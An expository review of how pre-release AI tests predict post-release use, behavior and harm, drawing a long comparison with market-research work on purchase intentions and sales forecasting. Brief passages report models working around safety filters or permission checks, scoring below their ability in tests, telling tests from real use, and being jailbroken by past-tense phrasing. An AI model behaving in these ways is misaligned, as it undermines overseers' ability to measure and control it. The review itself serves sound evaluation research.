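# How Well Pre-Release Testing Predicts the Use, Behavior and Harms of AI Systems

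## What a pre-release test is supposed to predict

Companies usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before releasing it. They measure how well it does tasks, look for dangerous abilities, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and sometimes watch people use it. A pre-release test is any measurement of this kind meant to help decide whether to release the system. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and now also write software and operate computers.

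Every pre-release test is used to make a forecast, even when nobody writes the forecast down. A developer who releases a model because it gave few harmful answers in testing expects it to give few harmful answers to the public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, notes that companies and governments partly rely on these tests for highly consequential release decisions. Makers of consumer goods face a similar problem. Since the 1950s, market researchers have compared what people say they will buy with what they then buy, and they have learned to correct part of the error. How large the error is for AI, and whether anyone can correct it in the same way, depends first on what the tests measure.

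### The kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. They are usually benchmarks, which have a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule so that a score of 80% means the same thing for every model. Testers often want to find the upper limit of a model's ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI bodies, describes how testers may rework their prompts over successive runs to reach that limit. An ordinary user who types a hasty question may get much worse results than these scores suggest.

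Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave. A model may be able to write a fraudulent email but still refuse almost every time. The natural result is a misbehavior rate, the number of unwanted responses of a defined kind per 100,000 responses.

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot program in which red-teamers tried, among other things, to make a travel chatbot give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. A successful attempt shows that a failure is possible and roughly how much effort it takes, but not how often ordinary users will run into it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) goes further and argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on how testers elicit the behavior, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how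 they sample.

The most formal kind of user study is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI and without it, for instance with only an internet search. Pilots are closer to real life because a limited group uses the system for their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for two versions of its Claude model includes a section on pilot use. Monitoring inside the company detected the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered.

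These methods can give different results for the same product. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: fixed prompts to confirm what an application can do, red-teaming to stress it, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organizations submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of them on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. A meal-planning chatbot scored 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.80 in field testing. A chatbot for discussing television series without giving away the plot scored 2.29 on fixed prompts and 4.29 in field testing. Part of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated, because the field scores include the testers' own opinions and the fixed-prompt scores do not. But with the expert annotators' labels alone, the field scores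 are 3.56 and 3.58, so the changes are still in the same directions. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner and three for the television chatbot. Still, the fixed-prompt results alone would have overstated the risk found in field testing for the meal planner and understated it for the television chatbot.

### Use, behavior and harm

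An outcome is what someone measures after launch and compares with the forecast, and "how did the release go?" mixes up three of them. Use is what people do with the system: how many conversations they have, and about what. Behavior is how the system responds in those conversations. Harm is what then happens to somebody. A chatbot can give a dangerous answer that its reader ignores, so bad behavior does not always lead to harm. A simple formula joins the three:

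expected harm = sum over uses of (number of uses × chance of bad behavior in that use × chance that the behavior causes harm)

If 1% of a million conversations are about health, there are 10,000 health conversations. If the model answers 2% of them badly, it gives 200 bad answers, and if 5% of those harm someone, 10 people are harmed.

Now suppose the developer measured the 2% and the 5% perfectly but misjudged how people would use the system, and health makes up 5% of conversations. That gives 50,000 health conversations, 1,000 bad answers and 50 harms, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of five even though every test result was correct.

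The overall misbehavior rate also depends on the mix of uses. Suppose a model gives bad answers in 2% of conversations about health and 0.1% of all others. If health conversations grow from 1% to 5% of the total, the overall rate rises from 119 to 195 bad answers per 100,000 conversations, even though the model hasn't changed. Someone tracking only the overall rate after launch might conclude that the model had got worse.

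Errors in the factors multiply. If the estimate of each of the three is half its true value, the forecast of harm is one-eighth of its true value. Errors can also cancel, so a forecast may be right only by chance, and the same method may fail for the next model.

The formula does not account for severity, so it counts a stomach ache and a death as one harm each. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A fuller formula would multiply each term by a measure of severity.

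The available tests cover the factors very unevenly. Propensity tests can help estimate the chance of bad behavior, as long as the testers' prompts resemble what users will type. User studies can help estimate the chance of harm if they follow what people do with an answer, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluations with representative numbers of human participants as uncommon beyond basic red-teaming. The number of uses gets the least attention. Benchmarks use their designers' mix of tasks rather than the public's, and according to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), real tasks are typically more complex and varied than curated ones. NIST designed its field tests partly to fill these gaps by recording what content people encounter and whether, how often and for whom it does good or harm.

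### What it means for a test to predict

Predictive validity is how closely a test result tracks the later outcome it is meant to predict. To measure it, a researcher needs a test result and an outcome for each of several models. A common summary is the rank correlation, which is 1 when the test ranks the models in the same order as their outcomes, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

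Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether common-sense benchmarks predict how models do on other tasks that need the same sort of everyday reasoning. They ran 23 models on four well-known benchmarks and eight such tasks. The benchmarks consistently helped to predict results on only a few of the tasks, including one about people's false beliefs, and they predicted results on sarcasm poorly. Newer versions of the benchmarks, made to fix known flaws, predicted no better. Because the eight tasks were also tests, the study gives no direct evidence about what happens after release. It does show that a benchmark's name is a weak guide to what it predicts, even for tasks that were presumably easier to predict than public use.

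A model can be highly accurate after launch even if its test results did little to predict that accuracy. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes measuring a medical exam benchmark by the chance that a model gets a real case right, given that it got a similar exam question right. If that chance were 71% and the model got 70% of all real cases right, the exam result would add only one percentage point. (These figures are invented.) In the paper's own experiment, the conditional figure likewise offered little improvement over plain accuracy on real cases, and accuracy was generally lower on real cases than on the exam.

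Some tests cannot predict much because their scores depend so heavily on who gives them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' responses on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A test's bias is how far its forecasts are too high or too low on average. Its ranking accuracy is how well it puts models in the right order, even if its absolute numbers are wrong. Calibration is adjusting a forecast using the errors of similar past forecasts, so that predicted rates match observed ones. The table shows two invented tests forecasting the misbehavior rates of three models, per 100,000 responses.

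| Model | Forecast from test 1 | Forecast from test 2 | Observed after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 120 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| Average error | −60 | 0 | |

Test 1 ranks the models in the correct order but is biased, because each forecast is a quarter of the true value. The errors in Test 2 cancel out, so it has no bias, but it ranks the models in reverse order.

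Which fault matters more depends on the decision. A developer who only wants the best of the three models should use test 1 and will correctly pick A. But suppose the rule is to release no model that misbehaves more than 50 times per 100,000. Test 1 would clear all three, even though B and C are over the limit. Test 2 would be worse, because it would block A and clear C, the worst of the three.

Test 1 is the one worth correcting, because each of its forecasts was too low by the same factor of four. The developer can therefore multiply the next forecast by four. If the test predicts a rate of 25 for a new model, the calibrated forecast is 100. If the true rate is then 90, the factor error (the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller) is about 1.1, compared with 3.6 without the correction.

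All of this depends on the factor staying the same from one model to the next. Had the three observed rates been 40, 30 and 270, the forecasts would have been too low by factors of 4, 1.5 and 9, and after a new test result of 25, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 225. The developer would know that the test underestimates the rate but still not know whether to release the model. The size of a test's past error therefore matters less than how much the error varies between models.

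### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2025, report that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in the real world. They call this the "evaluation gap."

Many benchmarks don't accurately measure what they are named after. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that wouldn't help with an open-ended one. Some benchmarks are outdated or cover a narrow set of tasks, and some models were trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination. In experiments, models have also scored below their real ability.

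A valid test score can still predict behavior poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to the original models' scores.

Finally, testers cannot think of everything. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A failure that nobody imagined is left out of the sum in the harm formula, so the forecast omits any harm it causes.

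Pre-release tests can overstate or understate what happens after release. On usefulness, the *International AI Safety Report* mostly describes tests that overstate it. An AI agent may write code that works, but a person then has to put a good deal of effort into its documentation and formatting before a real project can use it. On danger, the report warns that tests may understate the risk, partly because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use (evaluation awareness). No single correction would work for all AI tests, so each kind has to be checked separately against the outcome it is supposed to predict.

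Developers run into the gap in their own results. Anthropic, for example, tested whether its model could run an online influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to have become so easy that it could no longer distinguish between strong models. The targets of the campaign were also simulated, so the test could not measure how real people would react, which is the third factor in the formula.

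### Why purchase intentions are a useful comparison

A purchase-intention survey is one of the simplest pre-release tests. Before launch, a researcher describes a product to people and asks how likely they are to buy it. The survey costs little, and the outcome is easy to count some months later, because people either bought the product or did not. Market researchers have collected such pairs of survey answers and purchase outcomes for decades, across many products. They can use these pairs to measure bias, ranking accuracy and the steadiness of the error. They can also use them for calibration, for instance through conversion rates, the share of people giving a certain answer who later buy.

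After each task in NIST's pilot, field testers rated how likely they were to use the application again, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To forecast use from these ratings, evaluators need a record of how many earlier testers who chose "very likely" used the application again.

Pre-release testing of AI most resembles market research when it is used to predict use. The resemblance is weaker for behavior and harm, because a shopper's stated plan and a model's measured misbehavior rate go wrong for different reasons. Correcting the prediction takes the same arithmetic in all three cases, though. It requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one that their errors can be used to estimate its error. A new breakfast cereal has plenty of predecessors, but a new AI model has only a few, and its developer usually built it to do things those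 earlier models could not.

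## Why stated purchase intentions differ from purchases

In the standard purchase-intention question, researchers ask people how likely they are to buy a product within a certain number of months, and people choose "definitely will buy", "probably will buy", "may or may not buy", "probably will not buy" or "definitely will not buy". *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012), a review of some 60 years of research, cites a study in which 70 to 90 percent of market research firms' clients said they regularly used such measures. NIST used the same form of question when it asked its field testers how likely they were to use an application again.

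The quickest way to forecast purchases is to count everyone who picks one of the top two answers as an intender and predict that the same share of people will buy. If 30% are intenders, the raw forecast is that 30% will buy. Market researchers usually adjust this number before relying on it, and the right adjustment depends on why the raw forecast is inaccurate.

### What a "yes" means

Juster (1964), in *Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, argued that when a household says "yes", it intends to buy something, it is making a statement about probability. In the view of F. Thomas Juster, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, each household has a fairly definite idea of its chance of buying, say, a car within the year. It says yes if that chance is above a cut-off, the minimum chance implied by the wording of the question. Until the 1960s, most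 analysts had treated a "yes" as a plan and asked why some people failed to carry theirs out.

The cut-off can differ from 50%, depending on how people read the question. Someone who takes "plan to buy" to mean "have thought about it and might" could say yes at 25%, while someone who takes it to mean having worked out next year's budget and started shopping around would have to be nearly certain. Juster (1966), in *What Does an Intentions Survey Measure?*, used his own summer vacation as an example. He had made no plans to take his family away, but he thought it very likely that he would. He would probably say yes if asked whether he expected to go. He would say he didn't know if asked whether he intended to, and no if asked whether he planned to. Only a question about the chances would get the useful answer, about nine in ten.

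The wording of a question about intentions can change a forecast considerably. In an invented example, 10 of 100 households have a 70% chance of buying a washing machine this year, 20 have a 40% chance and 70 have a 5% chance, so on average 18.5 of them will buy. If households say yes to a question about "definite" purchases only when their chance is above 60%, there are 10 intenders. On average, 70% of these buy, and so do 13% of the other households. If they say yes to a question about "possible" purchases when their chance is above 30%, there are 30 intenders. On average, 50% of these buy, and so do 5% of the others. Counting every intender as a buyer gives a forecast that is much too low with the first question and much too high with the second, even though the households and their purchases are the same. The purchase rate is lower in both groups with the second question because the 20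 households that become intenders are less likely to buy than the first 10 and more likely than the other 70.

Juster found this pattern with questionnaires he sent in 1958 to about 33,000 households that subscribed to Consumers Union, a product-testing organization. He divided the households at random into five groups and worded the intention question differently for each. Juster (1964) reports in *Introduction and Summary* that intenders bought at higher rates than nonintenders for all thirteen products, whatever the wording. The more people a question classed as intenders, the lower the purchase rates were among both intenders and nonintenders. Juster did not consider this a convincing test of his hypothesis, because he had developed it partly from the same patterns.

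A better test came in 1964, when the US Census Bureau asked households the usual intention question and then, a few days later, asked most of them to rate their chance of buying on a scale from 0 to 10. Each number had odds printed next to it, such as "3 in 10". Interviewers returned after six months to find out who had bought a car. Juster's *Empirical Evidence* (1966) reports that 300 households had said they did not intend to buy one. Of these, 180 also put their chance at zero for the next six, twelve and twenty-four months, and they made 8 purchases, a rate of about 4%. The other 120 gave a chance above zero for at least one of those periods, and they made 24 purchases, a rate of 20%.

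The scale worked less well among people who did intend to buy. The chances they gave of buying within six months had little or no relation to who then bought, although this group was small and a strike had cut the supply of new cars. Across all households, the stated probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the intentions did, according to Juster's *Introduction and Summary* (1966). Every household that had answered "don't know" to the intention question could give a probability. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz also concluded in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting* (2002) that questions about probabilities yield more useful information than yes-or-no questions.

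### Why the error has no fixed direction

People often say that intentions always overpredict purchases, because talk is cheap. A piece of accounting in Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, shows why this can't be a general rule:

x = rp + s(1 − p)

Here p is the share of people who say they intend to buy, r is the share of those people who buy, s is the share of everyone else who buys, and x is the share of the whole population that buys. The formula is true by definition, since every buyer either stated an intention to buy or did not.

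The raw forecast is p, so its error is p − x, which equals p(1 − r) − s(1 − p). The first term is the share of people who intend to buy but don't, and the second is the share who don't intend to buy but do. The forecast is too high if the first share is larger and too low if the second is. The table shows the calculation for two invented products.

| | Familiar durable good | New product |
|---|---|---|
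| Intend to buy (p) | 10% | 40% |
| Intenders who buy (r) | 40% | 20% |
| Other people who buy (s) | 8% | 1% |
| All who buy (x) | 11.2% | 8.6% |
| Intenders who don't buy, as a share of everyone | 6% | 32% |
| Nonintenders who buy, as a share of everyone | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| Error of the raw forecast, in percentage points | −1.2 | +31.4 |

Most people who say they intend to buy the durable good don't, but the forecast is still slightly too low because 64% of the buyers are people who hadn't said they would buy. These nonintenders rarely buy, but they outnumber intenders nine to one. Hardly anyone buys the new product without having said they would, so almost nothing offsets the intenders who don't buy, and the forecast is more than four times too high.

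Stated intentions predicted actual car purchases in 1964 less accurately than they did purchases in the example of the invented durable good. Between 6% and 7% of the households in the Census Bureau experiment said they would definitely or probably buy a car within six months, and 17% bought one. Households that said they would definitely or probably buy, or might buy, within a year made only 37% of the purchases. Those that had said no made 48%, and the undecided made the rest. Without the strike, purchases would probably have been higher. The probabilities that households stated were also too low, averaging 12%. They were too low in an earlier trial in a Detroit suburb as well, where the average stated probability was 17% and the purchase rate was 22%.

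People overstate their purchases more consistently for new products than for familiar ones. Morwitz notes that a person who doesn't intend to buy is more likely to follow through on that intention than a person who does. But a familiar product can have so many nonintenders that those who buy anyway outnumber the intenders who don't, and total purchases then exceed stated intentions.

The identity also shows why a survey can predict purchases well one year and poorly the next. Suppose incomes rise, and the share of nonintenders who buy the durable good goes from 8% to 10%. Purchases rise from 11.2% to 13%, but the survey still finds 10% of people intending to buy. Juster thought this was a common problem, because nonintenders made most of the purchases and accounted for most of the change in purchase rates over time. Intentions can still track purchases if p and s rise and fall together, but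 they don't have to. In one test Juster reported, intentions explained only about a third of the variation in purchases over time.

### Three sources of error

Sun and Morwitz (2010), in *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*, sort the reasons for the gap between intentions and purchases into three. (Asking people about their intentions can also change what they buy, which is a separate problem.)

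Some of the error is already present when people take the survey, because they report their intentions inaccurately. They overstate behavior they think is desirable, and they often exaggerate their demand for new products, especially high-tech ones. They tend to rate options near the top of a list more highly. Some make little effort and settle for the first answer that seems reasonable.

Exaggeration of this kind raises p and lowers r, which makes a low r hard to interpret. In the new-product example, 20% of intenders bought. Suppose 15% of all the people surveyed really meant to buy and half of them did, while another 25% said they would buy just to be polite and only 2% of those did. The purchase rate among stated intenders would still be 20%, even though the rate among those who meant it was 50%.

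People can also state their intentions accurately and later change them. Someone who planned to buy a car loses a job or has to pay for a major house repair. Someone who didn't plan to buy one has an accident and needs a replacement. Sun and Morwitz give the example of a company that cuts the price of its personal computers by 30% after the survey. The survey answers could not have reflected the cut, which probably raises demand a lot.

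Unforeseen events widen the gap between intentions and purchases even when they are random. Juster pointed out that such events make intenders buy less often than they expected and nonintenders more often, because a surprise can only move a household that is certain of its plans away from them. So an 80% purchase rate among people who were sure they would buy does not prove that any of them exaggerated. Juster saw no inherent reason for random surprises to bias the total. A price cut or a recession can bias it, because most people respond in the same direction.

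Finally, people can keep a sincere intention and still not act on it. The shop may be out of stock, or finding the right model may take more effort than they expected. Sun and Morwitz treat this as an imperfect correlation between true intentions and purchases, which would remain imperfect even if everyone answered honestly and nobody's circumstances changed.

They add that individual people's errors do not cancel out in the total. Past surveys can show how much people tend to exaggerate, but not whether there will be a recession next year.

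### How closely intentions track behavior

Intentions predict a good deal of behavior. *The Theory of Reasoned Action* (Sheppard, Hartwick and Warshaw, 1988) pooled earlier research on how intentions lead to action and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior across 87 behaviors, which means that intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in what people did. For food choices, a later review, *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, found an average correlation of 0.45 across 60 data sets with about 29,000 participants. The results varied between data sets by far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

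The figures for household purchases can be much lower. In *Aggregate Intentions-Purchases Relationship*, Juster (1964) added up the intended and actual purchases of each Consumers Union household, weighting them roughly by price. Intentions explained only about a tenth of the differences in purchases between households. But when he grouped households by how much they intended to buy, the groups' average purchases rose steadily with their intentions and leveled off or fell only at the top. Much of the unpredictability in individual households averages out in a group, which helps a company that needs to predict its total sales but not which customers will buy.

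These correlations do not measure bias. In the two invented examples above, intending and buying correlate at 0.30 for the durable good and 0.33 for the new product, so intentions separate buyers from nonbuyers about equally well. Yet one raw forecast is off by about one percentage point and the other by 31.

*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 1997) compared past studies to find what strengthens or weakens the correlation between intentions and purchases. Intentions predicted purchases better for existing products than for new ones, and better for durable goods than for goods people use up. They also predicted better over short periods than long ones, and when the question named a specific brand or model rather than a whole category, such as cars. Having people judge several products side by side also improved prediction. Intentions correlated more strongly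 with the share of people who tried a product than with its total sales, which also depend on how much and how often each buyer buys.

The finding about short periods concerns the time until researchers count the purchases, not the period named in the question. In Juster's data, asking about plans for the next six months produced much the same pattern of answers and purchases as asking about "definite" plans for the next twelve. People seem to have taken the shorter period partly as a demand for more certainty, so it raised how likely a purchase had to be before they reported a plan, and their answers gave little information about when they would buy.

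The relationship between stated intentions and purchases can also depend on the type of product. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, reanalyzed several sets of intention and purchase data. For durable goods the relationship was a straight line, so each step up the intention scale added about the same amount to the chance of buying. For branded packaged goods, such as groceries, they found a threshold, with a different slope on either side. Moving from "definitely will not buy" to "probably will not buy" may then raise sales much less than moving from "probably will" to "definitely will". They also suspected that the errors in people's answers come from different sources for the two kinds of product. A forecaster who applied the straight line from refrigerators to breakfast cereal would therefore get the wrong answer, even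 with excellent data on refrigerators.

### Really new products

In the late 1980s, GO Corporation set out to sell a pen-controlled computer. It raised $75 million and attracted enormous publicity, but few people bought the product, and after six years the company was close to going out of business. Marketing researchers would call the pen computer a really new product, whereas a television with a better screen is only incrementally new. *Consumers' Response to Really New Products* (Feurer, 2021) dates this distinction to the late 1980s.

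*As time goes by* (Alexander, Lynch and Wang, 2008) found that people follow through less often on intentions to buy really new products, and that the shortfall grows with time. The dissertation behind it, *Learning, Thinking, Buying, Using* (Alexander, 2008), describes the design most fully. In 2004, Alexander asked 2,692 members of an online panel about 28 entertainment and communication products. For each product they didn't own, panel members said whether they intended to get it in the next six months.

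Those who did then rated how new it was to them by saying how sure they were of its benefits and of the trade-offs between benefits and costs, how much they would have to change their behavior, and whether it would let them do things they couldn't easily do already. The total could run from 4 to 20, but the products' averages ranged only from 8.87 for flat-screen televisions to 11.77 for blogging. A product's score had little to do with its age. Television streamed to a computer came out in the same year as flat-screen televisions but scored 11.32. Cell phones with text messaging counted as really new even though 66% of the panel had one, because the score came only from people who did not.

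Four months later, Alexander again surveyed people who had said they intended to get at least one of the 22 products at the two ends of the scale. The 620 who replied had stated 1,738 intentions between them. Based on a statistical model fitted to their answers, an estimated 28% to 37% of those who had intended to buy a flat-screen television had done so, compared with 13% to 19% for blogging.

Alexander also estimated the chance that someone who had not yet bought a product would buy it in a given month. One month after the survey, newness made no clear difference to this chance. After that, it rose from month to month for the least new products and tended to fall for the newest. People who put off buying a flat-screen television still meant to buy one, but people who put off starting a blog were losing interest.

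Alexander explains this with construal theory, which describes how people think about near and distant events. When a purchase is months away, people concentrate on what the product could do for them. When it is close, they think about the price and the trouble. A really new product has larger benefits and larger drawbacks than an ordinary one. Suppose that an ordinary product has benefits worth 1 and drawbacks worth −1, and a really new one has benefits worth 2 and drawbacks worth −3. If people count benefits double when they are surveyed, both products score 1 and are equally attractive. If they count drawbacks double in the shop, the ordinary product scores −1 and the really new one −4.

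The theory doesn't fit all of the results. It implies that follow-through should decline over time for every product, and faster for newer ones, but follow-through rose for the least new products. Another study in the dissertation suggests other causes. People who intended to buy incrementally new products were more likely to have made concrete plans to get them. They also came across more new information about the products afterwards, which may have kept the purchase in their minds.

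The evidence for a lower follow-through rate overall is weaker than the percentages make it look. They are based on 1,738 separate intentions, but those intentions covered only 22 products, and newness varied only between products. When Alexander treated each product as a single data point, newness had a statistically significant effect on follow-through only when the analysis also took account of price and how many people already owned the product. The gap grew over time either way. The study also relied on people's own reports of what they had bought, and it stopped counting purchases after November, before the six months were over.

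Alexander followed up only people who had stated an intention, so the study measures r but not s and cannot show directly that a raw forecast for a really new product would be too high. For blogging, the raw forecast would still very likely be too high. If 5% of people without a blog intended to start one and 16% of those who intended to did so, the forecast would be right only if more than 4% of the others also started a blog within four months. Only 6% of the panel had a blog to begin with. However, the large overestimate in the earlier example also depended on many people stating an intention, and people were less than a quarter as likely to state one for the newest products as for the least new.

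Buying a product does not determine how much its owner will use it either. Alexander and colleagues found that people within a week of getting a new technology product predicted their initial use of it less accurately when the product was really new.

Alexander concludes that forecasters need to discount stated intentions more heavily for really new products. The monthly figures suggest they need to discount them even more when the survey takes place long before people can buy. A forecaster who assumed that panel members planning to start a blog would follow through at the same rate as people planning to buy a flat-screen television would have predicted about twice as many new bloggers as there were.

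## How marketers turn intentions into sales forecasts

Market researchers correct stated intentions with conversion rates from earlier surveys. If three-quarters of the people who said they would "definitely" buy earlier products did so, researchers count each new "definitely" as three-quarters of a buyer. To forecast sales, researchers also have to estimate how many people will hear of the product, find it in a shop and buy it again.

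### From survey answers to sales

Suppose that 30% of the people in a survey say they will definitely buy a new snack and 40% say they probably will. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005), in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*, give 0.75 as the weight for "definitely" in BASES, a forecasting system that the research company Nielsen ran for many years. With an invented weight of 0.25 for "probably" and zero for the other answers, the calculation is:

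0.30 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.325

So 32.5% of people would try the snack if they all knew about it and could find it, compared with a raw forecast of 70%.

In practice many people will never hear of the snack. If the company expects its advertising to reach 50% of people, and 70% of people to shop where the snack is on sale, the forecast falls to 0.325 × 0.50 × 0.70, or 11.4%. If the advertising reaches only 30%, the forecast is 6.8%, although people like the snack just as much. (The multiplication assumes that keen buyers are no more likely than anyone else to see the advertising or to live near the right shop. If they are, more people will try the snack.)

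Forecasters have to estimate the weights using people who knew about the earlier products and could find them. Otherwise the weights already include the effect of poor advertising and distribution, and the forecaster subtracts it twice.

So far the forecast covers only first purchases. Suppose 40% of the people who try the snack buy an average of three more packs each that year. Every 100 people who try it then buy 220 packs in total. In a market of 10 million shoppers, the company sells about 2.5 million packs if awareness reaches 50% and 1.5 million if it reaches 30%.

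After the launch, the company compares the forecast with what happened and updates the weights. Suppose 9.1% of people tried the snack, instead of the forecast 11.4%. If awareness and availability went to plan, 26% of the people who could have bought the snack did so, instead of the forecast 32.5%. The weights were too high, and cutting both by a fifth gives 0.60 and 0.20 for the next forecast. But if only 40% of people had heard of the snack, the original weights would have given exactly 9.1%, and they should stay as they are. A company that looks only at total sales cannot tell these cases apart and may change weights that were right.

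Total sales also don't show which of the two weights was wrong. To find out, researchers have to go back to the people they surveyed and ask what they bought. Sun and Morwitz use the term "calibration sample" for a group whose intentions and purchases are both on record. Their model is much more elaborate than a set of weights, but it still needs such a sample before it can forecast purchases from intentions alone.

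### Where the conversion rates come from

For a product already on sale, a company can use the conversion rates from its last survey. For a new product, forecasters use rates from similar products or industry norms. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) point out in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* that the forecast's accuracy then depends on how much conversion rates vary among similar products.

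The reference class may need to be very narrow. Ipsos argues in *New Concepts Benefit From Wider Testing* that the discount for each answer should vary with the price, the product category and the group of customers. A good score for a product at $19.99 is usually not a good score for one at $5.99, and durable goods costing more than $200 follow a different curve from cheaper ones. Ipsos sells a forecasting system that combines purchase intentions with ratings of value and liking, so it has a commercial reason to criticize weights based on intentions alone.

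The conversion rate also depends on the survey method. Ipsos tested the same product idea in several ways and found that people gave lower scores by mail and online than in person. If people in a shopping mall say "definitely" more readily than people online, a smaller share of them will follow through. A company that moved its surveys online but kept the mall rate would then forecast too few sales.

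Even good conversion rates for the right product don't account for how the company sells it. Infosino's *Forecasting New Product Sales from Likelihood of Purchase Ratings* (1986) compared ratings from a mail survey a few weeks before a launch with what people bought afterwards. How the product was promoted and distributed had a significant effect on sales. Infosino's solution was to combine the survey with a limited market trial. The trial recorded real purchases under known conditions, and the survey answers helped extend the result to other customers, prices and versions of the product.

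A reference class from one country may not suit another. In *Simulated test marketing in emerging markets*, Korotkov, Occhiocupo and Simkin (2013) studied the use of such forecasting systems in Russia. The barriers they found included poor market data, a lack of local validations and lower forecast accuracy than in Western markets. Companies there often relied on expert judgment or simple tests instead.

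### ASSESSOR's two estimates

In 1978, Alvin Silk and Glen Urban described ASSESSOR, a forecasting system for packaged goods. It relies less on what people say they will do, because participants shop in a simulated store, typically in a mall, where the new product is displayed beside its competitors. They later use the product and answer questions about it. The system uses the results to make two forecasts of long-run market share, which Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn explain in *ASSESSOR Pretest Market Forecasting*.

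The trial-repeat model multiplies the share of people who will ever try the product by the share of those who will keep buying it. (A further factor adjusts for whether they buy more or less than the average customer.) Trial has two routes, buying the product and receiving a free sample:

trial = FKD + CU − (FKD × CU)

F is the share of participants who bought the product in the simulated store, K is expected awareness and D is expected availability. C is the share of people who will receive a sample, and U is the share of recipients who will use it. The formula's last term avoids double-counting people who both buy the product and use a sample. If 40% of participants bought the product in the store, awareness is 50% and availability is 70%, then 14% of people will try it by buying it. If 20% get a sample and half of them use it, 10% will try it that way. After subtracting the overlap of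 1.4%, total trial is 22.6%.

The repeat rate comes from a telephone interview after people have used the product. Suppose 60% of those who bought it say they will buy it next time, and so do 10% of those who didn't. If this pattern continues, the product's share among people who have tried it settles at 20%. At that level, 20 of every 100 people buy the product, and the 8 buyers who leave each time (40% of 20) are replaced by 8 of the others (10% of 80). The forecast market share is 22.6% × 20%, or 4.5%. Half of this model therefore still depends on stated intentions, even though it uses a simulated store.

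The preference model starts from participants' ratings of the brands they would consider. It raises each rating to a power, b, and divides it by the total for all the brands:

chance of choosing a brand = (its rating)^b / sum of (each brand's rating)^b

If someone rates three brands 8, 4 and 4, the favorite has a 50% chance of being chosen when b is 1 and a 67% chance when b is 2. ASSESSOR uses the value of b that best reproduces the brands participants bought on their last real shopping trip, usually between 1.5 and 3. Each ASSESSOR study therefore uses its own participants' purchases of existing brands to calibrate how strongly ratings translate into choices.

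The model then applies the formula to ratings that participants give after using the new product. Because all the participants know the product by then, the model multiplies the result by the share of the public who will consider it. In an example from Lilien and colleagues, the new product would take 24.3% of the market if everybody knew it and could find it. Only 23.5% of people will try it, so the forecast share is 5.7%, compared with 6% from the trial-repeat model.

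Lilien and colleagues suggest that when the two forecasts agree and the finances look good, a company may skip the test market and launch nationally. If the forecasts differ, the company should look for the reason, such as a low repeat rate. But both forecasts can be wrong even when they agree. In the example, the 23.5% in the preference model comes from the other model's estimate of trial, so both depend on the same guesses about awareness and availability. If the advertising reaches half as many people as planned, both will be much too high.

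### Checking ASSESSOR against test markets

Urban and Katz (1983), in *Pre-Test-Market Models*, compared ASSESSOR's forecasts with the shares that products later achieved in test markets, where a company sells a product in a few cities or regions before deciding on a national launch. The difference between the forecast and the test-market share had a standard deviation of 1.99 share points. This fell to 1.12 points after they adjusted for the awareness and distribution that the companies actually achieved and the free samples they actually gave out.

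If the forecast share is 6% and the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, the product's actual share will fall between 4% and 8% about two times in three. The adjustment narrows that range to between 4.9% and 7.1%. It removed about two-thirds of the error, measured as variance (the square of the standard deviation). Much of the apparent error in predicting shoppers' behavior therefore came from mispredicting the company's own launch.

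A manager deciding whether to launch can't use the smaller figure, 1.12, because it measures how well ASSESSOR predicts shoppers under known conditions, and nobody yet knows how the launch will go. The 1.99 measures how far the forecast is likely to be from the result. Both figures measure the spread of the errors, so neither shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average.

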